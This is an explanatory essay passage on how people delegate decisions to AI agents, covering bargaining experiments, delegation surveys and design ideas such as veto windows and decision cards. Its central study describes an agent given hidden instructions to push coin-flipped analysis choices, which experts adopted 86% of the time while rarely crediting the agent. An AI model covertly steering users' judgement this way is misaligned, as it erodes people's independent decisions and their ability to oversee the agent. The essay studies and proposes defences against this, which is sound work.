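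Yet the filter can't directly explain most of the stand-in's lead. Players completed 158 AI-assisted trades with the adviser, with an average gain of 3.20, and 160 with the stand-in, with an average of 3.29. The trades that people proposed without AI numbered 157 in the adviser games, with an average gain of 2.68, and 186 in the stand-in games, with an average of 3.11. Multiplying the number of trades by the average gain shows that about 88% of the difference in total gains came from trades that people had proposed themselves.

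Zhu and colleagues attribute this to spillovers, in which a stand-in's good offers improve the trades available to everyone. They estimate that these spillovers raised the gains of players acting without AI by 21.6%. But the adviser's accepted offers were almost as good and had no such effect, and players couldn't see which offers came from an AI. If the spillovers are real, much of the benefit of using a stand-in goes to other players, which gives an individual less reason to want one.

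### Why people preferred the adviser

Many of the players who preferred the adviser mentioned its performance, and many also mentioned trust, control or ease of use. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Players who wanted no AI also wrote about trust and control, and one was confident they made better decisions alone. Those who preferred the stand-in liked not having to decide.

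A wish for control can't fully explain the adviser's popularity, because the coach left players just as much control and was no more popular than the stand-in. Using the coach also took the most work, because players had to draft an offer, wait about ten seconds for comments and then revise it, all within a 60-second turn. The adviser may have been popular because it gave players control with little effort.

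Uncertainty about the AI's ability probably mattered too. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players that the agent bargained better than people, so a player who kept the final say was also protecting herself against an agent that might be bad at the game. An experimenter could separate the two motives by telling half the players how well the agent performs. If most of those players still chose the adviser, that would be good evidence that they valued control for its own sake.

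Players who preferred the adviser may have been reasonable. Players gained about $4.50 a game on average, and at that rate the stand-in's lead over the adviser was worth very roughly 60 cents a game to each player. Someone who enjoys bargaining might gladly pay that much to do it herself. The experimenters also assigned the value of every chip, so players didn't have to worry that the agent would misjudge what they wanted. With a real purchase, that worry is another good reason to keep control.

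### What people give up control for

In three conjoint experiments with 841 people in total, Schaap and Bosse asked participants to compare human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic settings. They varied the control and benefits on offer separately, which shows how much of one people will give up for more of the other. They found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Both control and benefits affected which decision-maker people chose, and their relative importance depended on the setting. Because participants chose between descriptions, the results are closer to stated approval than to acceptance.

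*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found similar differences between everyday tasks. It asked 289 US adults who had used AI before to judge one scenario from each of nine areas of life. They were most willing to hand over communication and travel tasks, and less willing to hand over tasks involving their health or profession. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the task less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for these factors.

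Designers can easily miss the concern about fulfilment if they measure only an agent's results. A keen cook may want help with her shopping but not with her menu, however good the agent's menus are. The survey also cites an audit of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. This may be partly because workers are too cautious and partly because they want to keep some parts of the job.

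### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A person who keeps the final decision may not make the choices leading up to it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what causes what.

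Each specialist had data from a fictional farming cooperative and had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped its farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The task required four choices between methods, and both options were defensible each time:

- measure the harvest per hectare, or per dollar of operating costs
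- compare how productive the farms were, or how much their productivity changed over time
- assess the effect for all the cooperative's members, or only for the farms enrolled in the programme
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

Such choices can decide the recommendation. Suppose half the farms are small and gain 8% from the advice, and the other half are large, gain 1% and produce nine-tenths of the output. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally, but only 1.7% if farms count by output. The cooperative wanted a gain of about 3–4%, so the analyst would recommend expanding the programme under the first method and ending it under the second, without making an error in either case.

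For each of the four choices, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to 86% when it favoured that option. One way to read this is that the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices and the analysts split evenly on the rest.

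According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the trial, 60% of analysts who had already taken a position switched to the agent's view when it disagreed. But analysts usually hadn't taken a position, since the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

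The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Its stated preference for expanding or ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet knowing only how the coins fell was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The recommendation depended on the estimate, which depended on the four earlier choices. This last analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated.

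### Did the analysts know?

When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

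However, the 15% figure doesn't prove that the rest were unaware of the agent's influence. People justifying a statistical method normally discuss the method, not who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, someone reading the justifications would have thought the analysts had weighed the options independently.

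It isn't clear that the analysts were wrong to follow the agent, because the options were all defensible, the analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent may also have improved the parts of the work that have a right answer. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says that serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. IT之家 doesn't say how the two groups were formed, so this is weaker evidence than the coin flips.

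The agent in the trial argued for one side because the researchers instructed it to. A normal agent might be less one-sided, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts with no strong views would agree on each of the four choices half the time. They would agree on all four only once in 16 times. If they use agents with the same preferences, and each analyst follows those preferences 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about a third of the time. A client who hires both for a second opinion may take their agreement as confirmation when it comes largely from the shared model.

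People can also fail to notice that their agent has done badly for them, because they may see only their own deal and have nothing to compare it with. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded in a marketplace on people's behalf, some using a weaker model, Haiku, and others the stronger Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports a clear gap in prices, but people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of the 28 people who used both, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is about what chance could produce. In the lottery experiment, people also did little better than chance at picking the more accurate agent.

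### Letting people adjust the result

The adjustments that Dietvorst and colleagues studied address people's refusal to use a good agent. Suppose an agent's plan is worth $100 to its users on average and their own plans are worth $60. If users must take the agent's plan unchanged and half of them accept it, the average result is $80. If they can make small changes that lower the plan's value by $5 on average, and 70% now accept it, the average rises to $84.50. But if they can change anything, and their changes lower its value by $25, the average falls to $70.50 even though 70% still accept it.

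The bargaining adviser resembles the last case. Players could change its suggestions without limit, and although slightly more people used it than used the stand-in, it hardly increased the group's gains. Limiting changes might work better. For example, a player could be allowed to change the stand-in's offer by only one chip before it went out. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the user a short period to veto the agent's move. This would also preserve some control while adding little delay.

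Limiting how much people can change an agent's choices makes sense only where the agent is better at the task. If the agent has misjudged how much a traveller dislikes early flights, her correction improves the plan, so there is no reason to keep it small. The right to adjust also doesn't help people who don't use it. The analysts could have changed every choice the agent made, but they usually kept the option it favoured.

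### Explaining a choice

Explanations are easy to produce, but they may increase agreement without improving decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which explanations led people to rely more on an AI without making the joint decisions more accurate, particularly when the AI was wrong. In the analysts' trial, the agent gave honest reasons for one option and people repeated them. People also seem to accept moral advice whether or not it comes with good reasons.

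Explanations help people understand an agent. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that decides from what it senses whether to step in or stay silent. Sixteen users could inspect the times it had stayed silent, and they rated this 6.4 out of 7 for helping them understand its decisions. They still disagreed with some of those decisions. One user accepted a silence but said of another, "Don't stay silent next time." That is useful because the user learned enough to object. The study also found that users treated judging one decision and changing the agent's future behaviour as separate choices, so an agent shouldn't automatically turn every complaint into a permanent rule.

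An explanation may also reveal that the agent made the right choice for the wrong reason. A traveller might be happy with a nonstop flight until she learns that the agent chose it because it thinks she is rich. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* creates this situation by building three advisers from each participant's values. One matches both her decision and her reasons, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Participants then say which adviser they would consult, which they would let draft a message, and which they would let act for them. The reasons should matter most for an agent that acts, since it will apply them to cases the user never sees.

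Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents reduce one-sided persuasion by presenting the best argument for each option. This gives the user more to read, and the agent must recognise that there is a choice to make. For a surprising purchase, two sentences may be enough, such as "This connection saves $160. The nonstop would be better if you walk slowly or dislike rushing."

### Asking first

An agent can ask the user to approve a choice it has already made, or ask for her view before giving its own. If it asks for approval, she already knows what it prefers. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest asking for her view first, and KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent. The trial included neither suggestion, so their effect on the 86% is unknown. In other research cited by *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, features that made people think before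 accepting advice reduced excessive reliance, but people found them less convenient or satisfying.

Asking the user questions helps most when the agent lacks information that only the user has. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about their users, so a few more questions might have helped more than better bargaining.

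An agent can't ask about everything, though. A question is worth asking if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer would change the agent's choice, L is the loss that the answer would prevent, and c is the cost of the interruption. If an interruption costs the traveller 50 cents' worth of attention and a wrong flight costs her $140, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong choice is above about 0.4%. For a $2 mistake in a grocery order, it should ask only above 25%.

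*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that agents designed together with their users tended to match them better where people gave similar answers to one another, which required little knowledge of the individual. The study warns that taking part in the design may lead people to trust such agents too much. Developers should therefore test an agent on new choices before telling users that it matches their preferences well.

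### Listing what the agent decided unasked

People can't adjust a decision or ask for an explanation of it if they don't know it was made. An agent can make many small decisions like this during a long task, and the analysts' trial shows that these decisions can determine the result.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) presents Sidecar, a tool that turns these hidden choices into short cards. People who watched an agent's running notes had found it hard to pick out the key decisions. Sidecar analyses the notes while the agent works and shows a card when the agent settles something the user hadn't specified, such as which formula to use or how to read an ambiguous instruction. Other cards suggest directions the user hasn't considered, such as tracking dietary restrictions in an organiser for a shared meal. The tool waits until it has a minimum amount of evidence, to avoid baseless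 cards.

Turner proposes a simpler version for data analysis, a file of standing instructions for the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes almost no effort to set up. But the agent may not report a choice that it doesn't recognise as one, and a long list can make the important choices hard to find among trivial ones.

The list is more useful if it contains only the choices that change the result, and a coding agent can often find these by trying the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses of the cooperative's data. If 15 of them support expanding the programme, the analyst can spend little time on the methods. If nine support it and seven don't, she has to decide which choices suit the cooperative's purpose, and she should tell its board that the data alone don't settle the question. Running the other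 15 analyses takes some computing time but needs her attention only when her judgment could change the recommendation.
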